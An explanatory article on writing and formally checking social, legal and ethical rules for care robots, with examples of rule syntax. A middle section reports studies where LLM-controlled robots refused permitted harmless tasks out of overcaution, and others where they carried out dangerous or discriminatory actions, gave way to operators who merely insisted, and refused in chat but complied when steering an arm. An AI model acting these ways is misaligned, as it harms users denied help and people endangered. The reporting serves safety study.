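# Formal normative requirements for social robots, and how to check them before deployment

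## What normative requirements for social robots are, and why they are written down

Social robots interact with people in homes, hospitals and care homes, where they fetch things, give reminders, watch for falls and hold conversations. A normative requirement states what such a robot must, may or must not do for social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural reasons. A simple example is "ask before phoning for help". Researchers write these requirements as short rules, each with a trigger, a response and usually a time limit, so that software can search the rules for contradictions and check a robot's design against them before deployment.

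The need for normative requirements grows as robots take on more demanding tasks. Hamilton, Stefanakos and colleagues (2022) observed in *Towards Adaptive Planning of Assistive-care Robot Tasks* that the assistive robots then used in social and health care mostly did simple tasks, such as supporting social and physical activities or monitoring halls, often with little regard for how people and robots would interact. That interaction needs more thought when a robot cooks with someone and may have to decide whether to phone for an ambulance.

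### One robot and three rules

The Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction (ALMI) project prototyped a robot of this more demanding kind. It combines TIAGo, a mobile robot with an arm made by PAL Robotics, with AI software for perception, speech recognition and planning. The robot is meant to support someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments who lives at home. Potential users and their carers at the ACE Alzheimer Center Barcelona helped the project choose two jobs for it. The robot helps the person cook a simple pasta dish by bringing the ingredients and reminding them of the steps, and it calls emergency support when the person is lying on the floor or a fire breaks out.

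Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, give three rules for this robot. In plain words:

| Rule | Trigger | Response and time limit | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | The user's scheduled meal time arrives | Tell the user within 10 minutes | If the user is occupied, remind them later instead |
| R2 | The smoke detector goes off | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | None |
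| R3 | The robot detects a person on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | If the person does not assent, do not call for 4 minutes |

These rules use two kinds of information, events and measures. An event happens at an instant, such as the alarm sounding or the robot placing a call. A measure is a value that the robot can read when it needs to, such as whether the user is busy or assents to a call. The robot doesn't have to do anything to receive an alarm, but it has to find out whether the user assents, most obviously by asking.

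The trigger is the event that brings a rule into force. It can include a condition on measures. None of these three rules has one, but R1 would if it applied only when the user was at home. The response is the event that the rule then requires or forbids, and the time limit sets how long the robot has to act or how long the ban lasts. An exception, called a "defeater" in the literature, begins with "unless" and cancels or replaces the response. The exception in R1 replaces it with a later reminder, and the one in R3 replaces it with a temporary ban on calling.

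A rule can also have a fallback, which begins with "otherwise" and specifies what the robot must do if the first response misses its time limit. The ALMI rules have none, but R2 could use one, such as "otherwise sound a loud alarm in the house", in case the phone line is dead. Unlike an exception, which applies when the usual response would be wrong, a fallback applies when that response was right but the robot failed to deliver it in time.

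### What sets normative requirements apart

Most of what engineers specify for a robot is not normative in this sense. For the ALMI robot, "bring the pasta to the user" is a functional requirement, which defines a task the robot is built to do. Caps on how hard the arm may press against a person and how fast it may move near one are physical safety limits. R3 is neither, because a robot could fetch every ingredient, stay within every force and speed limit, and still call an ambulance to the home of someone who had just refused one.

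A system can do well by functional and safety standards and still raise a normative question that is easy to miss. One example is the planning software that Hamilton and colleagues built for an assistive-care robot. Their simulated home has five rooms and 30 marked locations, and each stretch of route between neighbouring locations has a probability that the robot will get through. When the software predicts that the person will cross the robot's path, it lowers the probabilities along the shared stretch. In one case, the chance of completing the original route dropped from 97% to 40%, so the robot switched to another route with a chance of about 96%. So far, this is a sensible way to complete a task without crowding anyone.

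The robot may also ask the person to stand somewhere else. Hamilton and colleagues simulated 25,000 missions at each of eleven levels of human unpredictability. With a fully predictable user, the robot completed 99.82% of missions. About 45% of missions included at least one request that the user move, and some included as many as five. The score counted a mission as a success if the robot reached its final location. It did not include how often a frail person had to get up and make way in their own home, or what the robot should do if the person would rather not move. That was reasonable for an early study of path planning, but someone has to answer those questions before such a robot goes into a real home, and the answers would be normative requirements.

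The boundary between normative requirements and safety or functional ones is not perfectly sharp. R2 protects life, so it is a safety rule in the everyday sense, and calling for help is also one of the robot's two jobs. R2 is normative because it sets out when and how fast the robot must act towards people, based on a duty of care. Normative requirements can also change what the robot has to be able to do. ALMI doesn't need to check for assent in order to detect a fall or place a call, but this ability was added to its list of capabilities because, as Calinescu and colleagues describe it, existing ethical and legal frameworks for AI pointed to the need for it.

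### Why a principle is not enough

International bodies such as UNESCO and the OECD have published many principles for AI, including dignity, fairness and transparency. Engineers cannot test a robot against "respect autonomy", however, because the principle does not specify which situation to stage or how long the robot has to respond. It also does not specify which duty takes priority when respecting autonomy conflicts with preventing harm, so a robot that calls an ambulance and one that does not could both be said to comply.

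R3 supplies all of this. A tester can lie down on the floor, refuse help when the robot asks, and watch for four minutes to see whether it phones anyone. If it does, it has broken the rule, and two testers will agree about that even if they disagree about autonomy. The rule also settles the conflict of values openly, by giving the person's refusal priority for four minutes. A doctor or relative who thinks four minutes is far too long can object to that specific number.

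Writing the rules down also exposes mistakes. For example, R2 and R3 conflict if a smoke alarm sounds shortly after a fallen user has refused help, which is hard to notice when the requirements are unwritten.

The drawback is that R3 uses assent as a stand-in for autonomy, so a robot can obey the rule to the letter and still fail to respect a person's autonomy. A list of rules also can never be complete. Calinescu and colleagues concede this, citing Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance. A critic could therefore argue for relying instead on a system that has learned good judgement from examples. Large language models have been trained on a great deal of text about consent, medicine and fire, and they already serve as high-level controllers for experimental robots. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026), a study of such controllers, starts from the premise that no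 specification of safe behaviour can list every context.

### How robots driven by language models behave

The best-known early evidence comes from Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*. They tested two models for discrimination, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the small open model Mistral 7B. They wrote prompts that a robot's planning software might send, such as which facial expression to show a person or whom to ask for help, added a description of the person, and recorded the probability the model gave each option. GPT-3.5 chose to show blind and paralysed people a sad face. It assigned low trust to blind people as partners in manufacturing work. When choosing whom to ask for help cooking dinner, it almost always preferred someone without a disability to someone with one, whatever the disability was.

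In a separate safety test, Azeem and colleagues gave 31 harmful tasks to four chatbots available in December 2023. HuggingChat, running Meta's Llama 2, rated 10 of the tasks as acceptable, ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 rated 8 as acceptable, Google's Gemini rated 3, and Microsoft's Copilot rated 1. All four accepted an instruction to take mobility aids away from their users. ChatGPT and HuggingChat rejected a task labelled "sexual predation" but accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. This contrast is probably the study's most useful result for anyone writing requirements, because the models responded to the label but missed the harmful act, which is what a SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rule governs.

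These models are long out of date, and the chatbots answered each prompt only once per condition. Later work suggests that the problem persists in a different form. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) concerns cars, not social robots, but reports a similar pattern of discrimination. All the tested models, including Qwen-3, Llama-3.1 and Mistral, yielded less often to pedestrians described as paralysed, and Qwen-3 stopped for them only 10% of the time.

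In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) put 72 models in charge of a simulated care robot in a patient room and gave each one 270 harmful instructions in nine categories, checked against the American Medical Association's principles of ethics. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 and included Claude, Gemini, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek systems. On average, 54.4% of responses violated at least one principle. The median was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Models had more trouble refusing plausible-sounding commands, such as changing the settings on a medical device or delaying an emergency response, than overtly destructive ones. One instruction was to ignore a sounding alarm panel, which is close to the situation R2 governs. Extra training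 on medical text brought no significant overall gain in safety.

Nakao and Takemoto used GPT-5.4 to score written action plans, and switched off extended reasoning for nearly all the models. Their figures could therefore overstate how often the best current systems would fail in actual use.

Two studies from late 2026 tested newer models and let them move a robot arm. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on five dangerous tasks, including putting a can of compressed air on a burner and pouring bleach and ammonia into one cup. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3.8 Flash from Google. They refused 73% of the time when a user asked in text for step-by-step instructions, but only 19% of the time when they steered a simulated gripper.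 Six of the models also controlled a physical robot in the same way, and refused in 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but none on the physical robot.

Some of these failures were errors of perception. GPT-6 Sol, for example, never recognised a baby doll as a doll. Other failures had a different cause, since Claude Fable 5.1 read the bleach and ammonia labels in 21 of 22 trials and still went ahead with the pour in 18 of those 21. The study has only five tasks, each with a single wording, and one of them, stabbing a doll, harms nobody. Still, a fall from 73% to 19% is too large to be explained by wording.

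Alt's study examines what causes the drop, using eleven tasks in which the instruction is innocent but the scene makes it dangerous, such as storing a *Salmonella* culture in a fridge reserved for reagents. Each task comes in six versions, from a chat question about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated arm, and the information that reveals the hazard stays available throughout. The 11,480 episodes also included harmless variants and variants with a safe way out. On the dangerous tasks, the rate of hazardous actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% in the simulator. The three open-weight models account for the whole rise: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%, Kimi K3 from 12% to 80%, and Qwen3.8-27B from 42% to 90%. The three closed models, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Fable 5.2, showed no measurable increase.

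This seems to conflict with the finding by Sun and colleagues that every model they tested refused less once it controlled the arm. Both studies tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and in Alt's they carried out the hazardous action in at most 10% of episodes in any setting. The set-ups differ in ways that could matter. Alt's models called ready-made skills such as "pick" and "pour" and could look up what a container held, while Sun's mostly steered the gripper from camera images and had to infer that a heated can may burst. Missing information can't fully explain the difference, because giving Sun's models a list of the objects did not restore their refusals, and neither study isolates the cause.

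Among the closed models in Alt's simulator, Claude Fable 5.2 obeyed a dangerous instruction outright in only 2 of 220 episodes, but gave way in 54 more after the operator insisted. Across all models, most reversals followed a reassurance that contained no new information about the hazard. The two GPT models never gave way, but they left 20% and 28% of the harmless tasks unfinished.

### What this means for written rules

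On this evidence, a model's good conduct in one setting is a poor guide to its conduct in another. The same model can refuse a request in chat but carry it out when controlling a robot arm, or appear reckless in one laboratory's tasks and overcautious in another's. A written rule stays the same when the developer changes the model, the interface or the robot, so the developer can check each new version against the same definite standard.

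A care robot also has to do more than refuse correctly. R1 and R2 require action by a deadline, so a robot that does nothing out of caution when the smoke alarm sounds breaks R2, as does one that obeys an order to ignore the alarm. None of these studies measured whether the robot took a required action in time. Alt concludes that robots also need rules for operators who insist, covering who may override a safeguard and what the override must contain. R3 is a small example of such a rule, since it specifies whose refusal counts and for how long.

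The studies show that learned behaviour is an unreliable substitute for rules, but none of them put a robot under SLEEC rules, so they don't show how many of the failures rules would have prevented. A rule about bleach can't help if the robot can't tell bleach from water. It is probably sensible to divide the work as the ALMI design does, where learned components recognise the person on the floor and interpret the answer to "shall I call someone?", and a rule that people have agreed on determines what the robot does next.

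### Where the approach came from

This work draws on two older fields. Machine ethics, which developed largely in the 2000s, studied whether a machine could make moral decisions and how to build one that did. In requirements engineering, the part of software engineering concerned with specifying what a system must do, engineers had long struggled to turn vague goals into specific properties. The SLEEC approach combined the two fields in 2022, with a process for deriving rules from principles and a robot that helps people dress as its first example. Such a robot needs written rules telling it to ask permission and close the curtains, which a human carer would do without being told.

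The aim was more modest than that of much machine ethics. People do the moral reasoning, and the robot follows the resulting rules. The word "empathetic" in the acronym refers to a capacity of the designers, who have to notice when things are going badly for someone, and nobody expected to build empathy into the robot.

A dedicated language for writing the rules came next, in 2023. Tools for finding faults in whole rule sets followed in 2024, and a full account of how to verify a robot's design against the rules in 2025. *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and five co-authors, 2026) is a tutorial that goes through the whole sequence, again using the dressing robot. Much of this literature comes from overlapping teams centred on the universities of York and Toronto. Its two standard examples, the dressing robot and ALMI, are research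 systems that nobody has yet reported using in routine care.

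## Turning principles into rules with the people affected

A rule like R3 begins as a principle, here respect for autonomy, and people then have to decide what the principle requires of a particular robot. Requirements engineers call this elicitation. For this step, Calinescu and colleagues use the procedure that launched the SLEEC approach in 2022. The procedure's worked example is the dressing robot, which also monitors the user's wellbeing.

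### One request, followed through every step

The developers first list what the robot can sense and do, because a rule about facial expressions, for example, is useless for a robot that can't read faces. The dressing robot has arms that handle clothing, cameras that follow the user's movements, speech recognition, a synthetic voice and a touchscreen. It can open and close the curtains through the home automation system and call a remote support team by voice or video. The user wears a smart watch that detects falls.

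The participants then choose the principles that matter for this robot in this setting. The 2022 procedure starts from seven duties listed by the philosopher W. D. Ross, among them keeping promises, justice and not harming others. It adds principles from law, professional codes, AI guidelines and cultural sources. It doesn't rank the principles, because which one matters most depends on the situation. For the dressing robot, the relevant principles include autonomy, privacy and avoiding harm.

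A robot can't detect an abstract principle such as autonomy, so each principle needs a proxy, something more concrete that stands in for it. The proxies for autonomy are the user's assent and the user's instructions. For avoiding harm, they are physical and psychological wellbeing. For privacy, they are handling personal data properly and not intruding on someone who is undressed.

Next, the participants link each proxy to the capabilities that could serve or damage it. They link speech recognition to assent and instructions. Health professionals linked the robot's voice to psychological wellbeing, because a voice can reassure. Participants link the voice-only support call to wellbeing and to privacy, since a user who needs help may be undressed. Someone can then draft a rule for each link. One early draft rule had the robot tell the user when it couldn't find a garment, and another had it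 open the curtains when asked.

The last step is the search for exceptions. The participants ask which principle the draft might harm, add an "unless" clause to deal with it, and ask the same question about the new version. The curtain rule went through these drafts:

| Draft | What the robot does when the user asks it to open the curtains | Problem that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens them | People outside may see the user undressed |
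| 2 | Opens them, unless the user is undressed, in which case it refuses and explains why | The refusal may cause the user serious distress |
| 3 | As in draft 2, but opens them if the user is highly distressed | People outside may see a user who is both undressed and distressed |

Draft 1 follows from autonomy. Draft 2 puts privacy first, and draft 3 puts preventing psychological harm ahead of privacy. The participants set these priorities by judgment, not by a formula. They rate the severity of each effect as low, moderate or high, and decide which principle matters most in that situation. They could refine the rule further, for example by letting the robot open the curtains at night when the lights are off and nobody can see in. The procedure has no natural end point, so they stop when another round no longer seems likely to improve the rule.

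Draft 3 is debatable. Someone who is confused and upset may be worse off if people in the street can see them, and a carer would probably try a dressing gown before giving in, an option the rule doesn't mention. A nurse who reads the draft can notice the omission and propose another exception, which would be much harder if the same choice were written only in the robot's software.

*Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) gives a later version of the rule with time limits. The robot must open the curtains within 60 seconds. If the user is "underdressed", it must instead refuse within 30 seconds, unless the user's distress is above medium, in which case it must still open them within 60 seconds. The new wording covers someone who is partly dressed and treats distress as a graded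 measure, but it no longer requires the robot to explain why it refuses.

Even specialists can easily get double exceptions wrong. The same article describes control software that refuses the request if the user is underdressed or highly distressed, although the rule says the curtains should be opened for a highly distressed user. The article reports that the design passed its check against this rule, so the mistake is probably in the description, not the design. The next section covers the rule language, which determines how to read nested exceptions.

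### How rules change the robot

Elicitation can show that a robot lacks an ability it needs. An unconscious person can't assent to a call for help, so R3 would stop the ALMI robot from calling for help for the person who needs it most. Calinescu and colleagues fix the rule by applying its exception only when the person is responsive and withholds assent. The robot then needs a way to tell whether someone is responsive, for instance by asking "Are you okay?" and using trained perception software to check for a reply.

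A robot's useful capabilities can also raise concerns. A camera helps a care robot recognise residents and notice falls, but it also records people, including visitors who never agreed to it. An infrared or ultrasonic motion sensor raises fewer privacy concerns, so the participants may ask the developers to use one instead if it works well enough. The distress exception in the curtain rule creates a similar problem, because the robot has to estimate the user's emotional state from their voice, face or heart rate to apply it. According to the 2022 procedure, the EU AI Act, then still a proposal, might oblige the operator to tell users about such a system, so an exception added out of empathy may require a legal rule as well.

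Developers may have to revise the rules and the robot's capabilities several times. If they never find a combination that works, Calinescu and colleagues say they should stop the project, and consider this a good outcome because it keeps a robot that would violate norms out of people's homes. The principle is sensible but will be hard to follow, because a company that has already paid for a prototype has a strong incentive to treat unresolved disagreement as close enough to agreement.

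### Who takes part, and what they write

The 2022 procedure calls for a broad group that includes users, carers, health practitioners, advocacy groups, developers, ethicists, lawyers and community leaders. Developers know what the robot can sense and how reliably. Users and carers know what a refusal usually means and which intrusions people mind. Lawyers can point out duties the others wouldn't think of, and ethicists are practised at spotting when two principles conflict. Community and religious leaders can explain norms about dress or touch that outsiders might miss. Calinescu and colleagues warn that these groups often lack a common language, so non-technical participants ask for things the robot can't do and engineers overlook subtleties in the norms.

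Getir Yaman and colleagues tested how well experts could write rules in the SLEEC language. The five experts had backgrounds in engineering; ethics; law and ethics; psychology and ethics; and moral psychology and law. They wrote rules for the dressing robot and for a firefighting drone, first alone and then in joint sessions. They generally found the language intuitive, but their drafts had several problems.

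The most basic problem was that different experts wrote what was really the same rule but used different names for the robot's capabilities, which caused the conflicts that the checking software reported for the dressing robot. Some experts also wanted vague times such as "in a few minutes" and had to replace them with exact ones. Experts asked for two other forms that the language didn't allow. They couldn't forbid an action without a time limit, because that would disable the capability permanently, and they couldn't require two actions in one response. Some rules seem to get around the second restriction by combining both actions under one name, such as "InformUserandReferToHumanCarer". The software accepts such a rule, but the rule treats the two actions as a single event, even though a robot could inform the user and then fail to contact the carer.

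Many rules relied on abilities the robots didn't have, including eight of the 14 rules for the dressing robot. The researchers had encouraged the experts to imagine extra capabilities, to see how much the language could express, so this figure probably overstates how often the problem would arise in an ordinary project.

Similar problems appear in the University of Toronto's *CSI Cobot (Confident Safety Integration for Collaborative Robots)*, a published set of 20 rules that stakeholders wrote for an industrial robot working alongside people. Two of the rules are identical, and none has a time limit. Some required actions are too vague to test, such as to "account for human randomness" whenever the robot moves, or to "consider appearance". After software had analysed the rules, the stakeholders proposed seven new rules and three new events, including a person behaving unpredictably. One of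 the new rules requires the robot to stop when this happens. A tester can stage that, but the team would still have to agree on what counts as unpredictable.

### Language models as drafting aids

Software has trouble detecting mismatched names because it treats each name as a label with no meaning. In a hospital where all the users are patients, "meeting the user" and "meeting the patient" are the same event, but the software counts them as two. It also misses contradictions that are obvious to people. For example, one rule might require muting notifications when the battery is low while another requires sending the user a warning at the same time, and the software would treat these as unrelated actions.

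Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, used ChatGPT to fill these gaps. They gave the model the names in a rule set and asked it which ones meant the same thing, implied each other, excluded each other or had to happen in a certain order. The prompt included an example of each relation, and the model had to give a reason before its verdict. A separate program then removed answers that contradicted each other. Consistent answers can still be false, so people reviewed what remained.

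The researchers tried this on nine existing rule sets, including those for ALMI and the dressing robot. The model proposed 103 relations. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist reviewed them, and a majority accepted 53. They accepted five of the seven proposals for ALMI but only six of 25 for a driverless-car system, and the model proposed none for the dressing robot. Adding the accepted relations exposed 13 faults that earlier checks had missed, and the reviewers judged all 13 to be real.

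An error rate of one half may be tolerable here because checking a system's proposals took a reviewer between four and 30 minutes. The study doesn't measure how many true relations the model failed to propose. Those omissions matter more for safety than wrong proposals, which a reviewer can reject, because checking the list of proposals doesn't reveal what is missing from it.

Feng and colleagues also compared ways of eliciting rules from scratch. A philosopher and a psychologist wrote 19 rules without guidance for Tabiat, an app for people with chronic lung disease. A lawyer and a doctor followed the 2022 procedure for Casper, a robot that supports people with dementia, and wrote 57 rules, with 24 conflicts that they had not removed by hand. The pairs then swapped systems and used the guided procedure with the language model and automated checks. They produced 28 rules for Tabiat and 26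 for Casper, with no known faults left, but this took at least twice as long as the guided procedure alone.

Guidance does seem to make people cover more issues, and a large set of rules clearly needs automated checks, but the comparison is too small to show much more. The unguided and guided trials involved different people and different systems, so the increase from 19 rules to 57 could have several causes. The participants were also co-authors of the paper, although they didn't help develop the method. The model did slightly worse in this part of the study, with 64 of its 145 proposed relations correct.

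These figures come from long-outdated models, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes. In their 2026 survey of the available methods, Calinescu and colleagues cite no repeat of the test with a newer model. They mention a 2025 tool by Alex Kleijwegt, Sinem Getir Yaman and Radu Calinescu that uses language models to help people understand and fix faults in their rules, but they give no error rate for it.

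In the 2024 study, people still wrote the rules and used the model only to suggest how the terms were related. Giving a model a larger role calls for caution, because one with the kind of prejudice against disabled people that Azeem and colleagues found could reproduce it in a rule that looks neutral and official.

### Whose norms count?

The drafting studies show that experts can write usable rules, but not that the rules match what users want. None of the five experts in the trial by Getir Yaman and colleagues took part as a user or carer, and Feng and colleagues relied on their own co-authors. An ethicist may be good at noticing that privacy and autonomy conflict over the curtains, but still not know which matters more to the person getting dressed.

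Cultural differences make this harder. One of the experts' rules for the dressing robot says that a user with "dressPreferenceTypeA" and "genderTypeB" should be dressed in "ClothingX", unless the user says otherwise. The experts knew that norms about clothing and gender mattered, but they didn't specify what those norms were. A rule for DAISY, a system that helps assess patients arriving at a hospital emergency department, forbids physically examining patients of a particular religion, which it doesn't name, unless the patient directs otherwise or there is a medical emergency. The exceptions help, but the rule still relies on a guess about what patients want based on their religion, and people of the same faith, or in the same household, may want opposite things.

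Some older evidence suggests that people's values affect what they want a system to do. Kayal, Brinkman and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Supportive Technology Based on User Values*, studied conflicts over sharing a person's location. When commitments conflicted, their model predicted that the user would want the system to keep the one that best supported the user's values. In a study with 396 people, information about values significantly improved the predictions. If people with different values want different outcomes, no single expert rule can suit them all. However, location sharing is very different from being undressed in front of a robot, so the finding may not apply there. Predicting what people want also does not replace asking them.

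One reply from defenders of the SLEEC approach is to involve more of the people affected, which the 2022 procedure already requires. According to the procedure, participation makes the resulting rules more legitimate, though discussion may expose deeper disagreements instead of settling them. But the people who take part in a design project, as potential users and carers did for ALMI, won't be the ones who later live with the robot, and a visitor or a spouse may never get a say.

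Another reply is to leave some choices open until the robot reaches a home. In the SLEEC language, developers can leave the value of a constant in a rule blank for someone to set at deployment, for example to reflect the user's preferences. The four minutes in R3 could become such a setting. Someone who falls often and hates the fuss might choose ten minutes, while another person might choose one minute. This works well for numbers and simple preferences, but less well when the household disagrees about what the rule should be. Someone also still has to decide which settings a user with dementia can change and which a relative can change for them. Few people would want the two-minute limit in R2 to be adjustable, because a fire can also kill the neighbours. Norms that change after deployment raise further problems, which the section on monitoring and enforcement covers.

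The third reply is to work out a rule's exceptions with the people it affects. Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, do this for a robot that must choose between respecting a person's autonomy and preventing harm when the person is due to take medication. They use a decision ladder, a human-factors diagram that breaks a decision into steps, from noticing an event to choosing and carrying out a response. Stakeholders help fill in the ladder, and the researchers turn the result into rules with exceptions. What the robot should do depends on how urgently the person needs the medication.

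It is useful to negotiate about urgency. A daughter who puts safety first and a father who wants to be left alone may never agree about autonomy in general, but they might agree that he can skip a vitamin tablet and that the robot should call someone if he refuses insulin. They still have to settle the cases in between, and sometimes they won't be able to. Under the 2022 procedure, people should then record the conflict and agree on a policy for handling it. For the medication robot, that policy might be to pass the decision to a human carer.

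## Writing a rule: trigger, response, time limit, exception and fallback

A group can agree that the robot should "call for help within four minutes unless the person refuses" without deciding what it should do if the person refuses after three minutes. Ordinary English leaves such cases open. The SLEEC language gives "when", "within", "unless" and "otherwise" fixed meanings, so that two people or two programs should interpret the same rule as requiring the same behaviour. They usually do, but in some of the cases where they differ, a person urgently needs help.

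Two groups have published exact definitions of what a rule means. At York, Getir Yaman and colleagues turn each rule into a small process that accepts or refuses events as time passes. In a project led from Toronto, Feng, Townsend and colleagues define a rule by the traces it allows (*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, 2024). A trace is a finite list of moments in time order, with the clock time, the events and the value of every measure at each moment. The Toronto definition is easier to apply by hand, and the two agree on most rules.

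### Declaring the names

A SLEEC file begins by declaring what the rules can mention. For the ALMI robot it might start like this:

```
def_start
  event SmokeAlarm
  event PersonOnFloor
  event SupportCalled
  measure userAssents: boolean
  measure roomTemperature: numeric
  measure distress: scale(low, medium, high)
  constant CALL_LIMIT
def_end
```

By convention, event names start with a capital letter, measure names start with a lowercase letter, and constants are written in all capitals. A measure can be true or false, a number, or a point on an ordered scale. For example, a rule can test whether distress is above medium. Getir Yaman and colleagues assume that a measure has a value whenever the robot needs it, which is reasonable for a thermometer reading but causes problems for assent.

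### Trigger, response and time limit

The smallest useful rule has one trigger and one response with a time limit. R2, the smoke rule, becomes:

```
R2 when SmokeAlarm then SupportCalled within 2 minutes
```

A trace satisfies R2 if, every time SmokeAlarm happens, SupportCalled happens at that moment or at most two minutes later. If the alarm happens at 0:00, a call at 1:40 satisfies the rule, but a first call at 2:10 breaks it. A call at 0:00 followed by an alarm at 0:30 and no further call also breaks it, because a response can't come before its trigger. A trace with no alarm satisfies R2 whatever else the robot does.

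If the trigger has a condition, as in "when SmokeAlarm and userAtHome", the robot reads userAtHome at the moment of the alarm. If the value is false then, the rule creates no duty, even if the user walks in ten seconds later.

Under the Toronto definition, each occurrence of the trigger starts a separate time limit. If the detector sounds at 0:00 and again at 1:00, a single call at 1:30 satisfies both duties, but a robot that calls at 0:30 has to call again by 3:00. If the detector sends a new event with every beep, a robot that follows the rule would call the emergency line repeatedly. The developers can prevent this by declaring one event for the start of the alarm instead of one for each beep.

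Leaving out the time limit is risky because the two definitions interpret a missing limit differently. One of York's example rules for a firefighting drone is "when CameraStart and personNearby then SoundAlarm", which warns a bystander that the drone is filming. York's definition lets the alarm sound at any later time, so no finite trace can show that the drone broke the rule. Toronto's convention treats a missing limit as zero, so the alarm must sound at the same moment as the camera starts. An example in Feng and colleagues' study of language models depends on this convention. They say that "when A then B" always conflicts with "when A then not B within 10 minutes". If B had no deadline, it could happen in the eleventh minute and satisfy both rules.

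The difference affects every rule in the CSI Cobot set, because none of them has a time limit. The remedy is to give every rule a numeric time limit, even if the group has to argue about the number.

### Forbidding something

Another drone rule bans an event:

```
Rule3 when SoundAlarm then not GoHome within 5 minutes
```

Rule3 forbids the drone from returning to its home base within five minutes of sounding its alarm, because its human operators may be standing there and would not want it to land beside them with the alarm blaring. If the alarm sounds at 0:00, a return at 3:00 breaks the rule and a return at 5:30 satisfies it.

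Under York's definition, a ban without a time limit would make the rule's process wait forever, so the experts had to put a limit on every ban. The process for Rule3, for example, waits five minutes and then goes back to monitoring for the next alarm.

Published rules still omit the time limit. The DAISY triage rule mentioned earlier begins "when MeetingUser and patientXReligion then not ExaminingPatient", with no limit. York's grammar doesn't allow a rule without one. Toronto's convention treats a missing limit as zero, which bans the examination only at the instant of meeting, so DAISY could start examining the patient one second later. The drafters presumably wanted the ban to last for the whole visit, which no fixed number of minutes can express exactly.

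### Exceptions, and when the robot checks them

R3, the rule about a person on the floor, has an exception with its own response:

```
R3 when PersonOnFloor then SupportCalled within 4 minutes
   unless (not userAssents) then not SupportCalled within 4 minutes
```

When the robot detects the person, it reads userAssents, whose value determines which of the two responses applies. If the person falls at 0:00, a call at 3:00 satisfies R3 if the person assents and breaks it otherwise.

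An exception can also have no fallback. On its own, "unless (not userAssents)" cancels the duty to call but does not forbid calling, so a robot that phones an ambulance for someone who has just refused one still obeys the rule. A drafter who wants to protect the refusal has to add an explicit ban on calling. An exception without a fallback is logically equivalent to an extra condition on the trigger, and Feng and colleagues' software rewrites "unless underDressed" as "and not underDressed". The "unless" form still helps people because it separates the normal case from the objection that someone raised to it.

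The general pattern "when e and p then r within d unless q" translates into metric temporal logic, a standard notation for statements about what happens and by when. The following formula can be derived from the Toronto definition:

$$\mathbf{G}\big((e \wedge p \wedge \neg q) \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,d]}\, r\big)$$

$\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment of the trace", and $\mathbf{F}_{[0,d]}$ means "at some moment between now and d later". Under the formula, whenever e happens while p is true and q is false, r must follow within d. For a ban, the part after the arrow becomes $\mathbf{G}_{[0,d]}\,\neg r$, which means that r must not occur within d. If the exception has its own response r′ with limit d′, the rule needs a second formula, $\mathbf{G}((e \wedge p \wedge q) \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,d']}\, r')$.

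The exception q is to the left of the arrow, beside the trigger. The robot checks q only once, when the trigger occurs, so later changes in q make no difference. York's definition has the same effect, because its process must read the measures before any time passes.

### Fallbacks and their clock

With a time limit added, the fallback suggested earlier for R2 looks like this:

```
R2 when SmokeAlarm then SupportCalled within 2 minutes
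   otherwise LoudAlarm within 1 minute
```

The fallback's time limit starts when the first limit runs out, not when the smoke alarm sounds. If the smoke alarm sounds at 0:00 and the robot makes no call, the loud alarm is due between 2:00 and 3:00, so sounding it at 2:40 satisfies the rule and sounding it at 3:20 breaks it. In temporal logic, the part after the arrow becomes $\mathbf{F}_{[0,d]}\, r \vee \mathbf{F}_{[d,\,d+d']}\, s$, where s is the fallback and d′ is its limit.

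A fallback carried out before the time limit expires doesn't count. Suppose the robot finds at 0:10 that the phone line is dead and sounds the loud alarm immediately. That is better than waiting, but the robot must sound the alarm again after 2:00 or break the rule. If the robot can detect a dead line, it is safer to have a separate rule triggered by that event and keep the fallback for failures that nobody foresaw.

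Both grammars allow a fallback only after a required event with a time limit. A required event with no deadline can't be late, and waiting longer can't undo a forbidden action the robot has already taken.

A fallback can contain its own exception, which the robot checks when the fallback begins. In Toronto's version, "otherwise" binds more tightly than "unless", so a fallback at the end of a rule belongs to the last exception's response, not to the main response. York's language has curly brackets to make the grouping explicit.

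### If the person withdraws consent

Suppose someone falls at 0:00 while userAssents is true, and at 1:30 says, "No, don't call anyone." R3 fixed the duty at 0:00, so the robot must still call by 4:00 even though the person has refused. The opposite case is more dangerous, because someone who refuses at 0:00 and asks for help at 1:00 has to wait until the ban on calling ends at 4:00.

R3 also reads assent too early. At 0:00 the robot has only just noticed the fall and hasn't asked anything yet, so userAssents can hold only an old answer or a default. Treating the answer as an event fixes this:

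```
A1 when PersonOnFloor then AskAssent within 10 seconds
A2 when AssentGiven then SupportCalled within 1 minute
A3 when AssentRefused then not SupportCalled within 4 minutes
```

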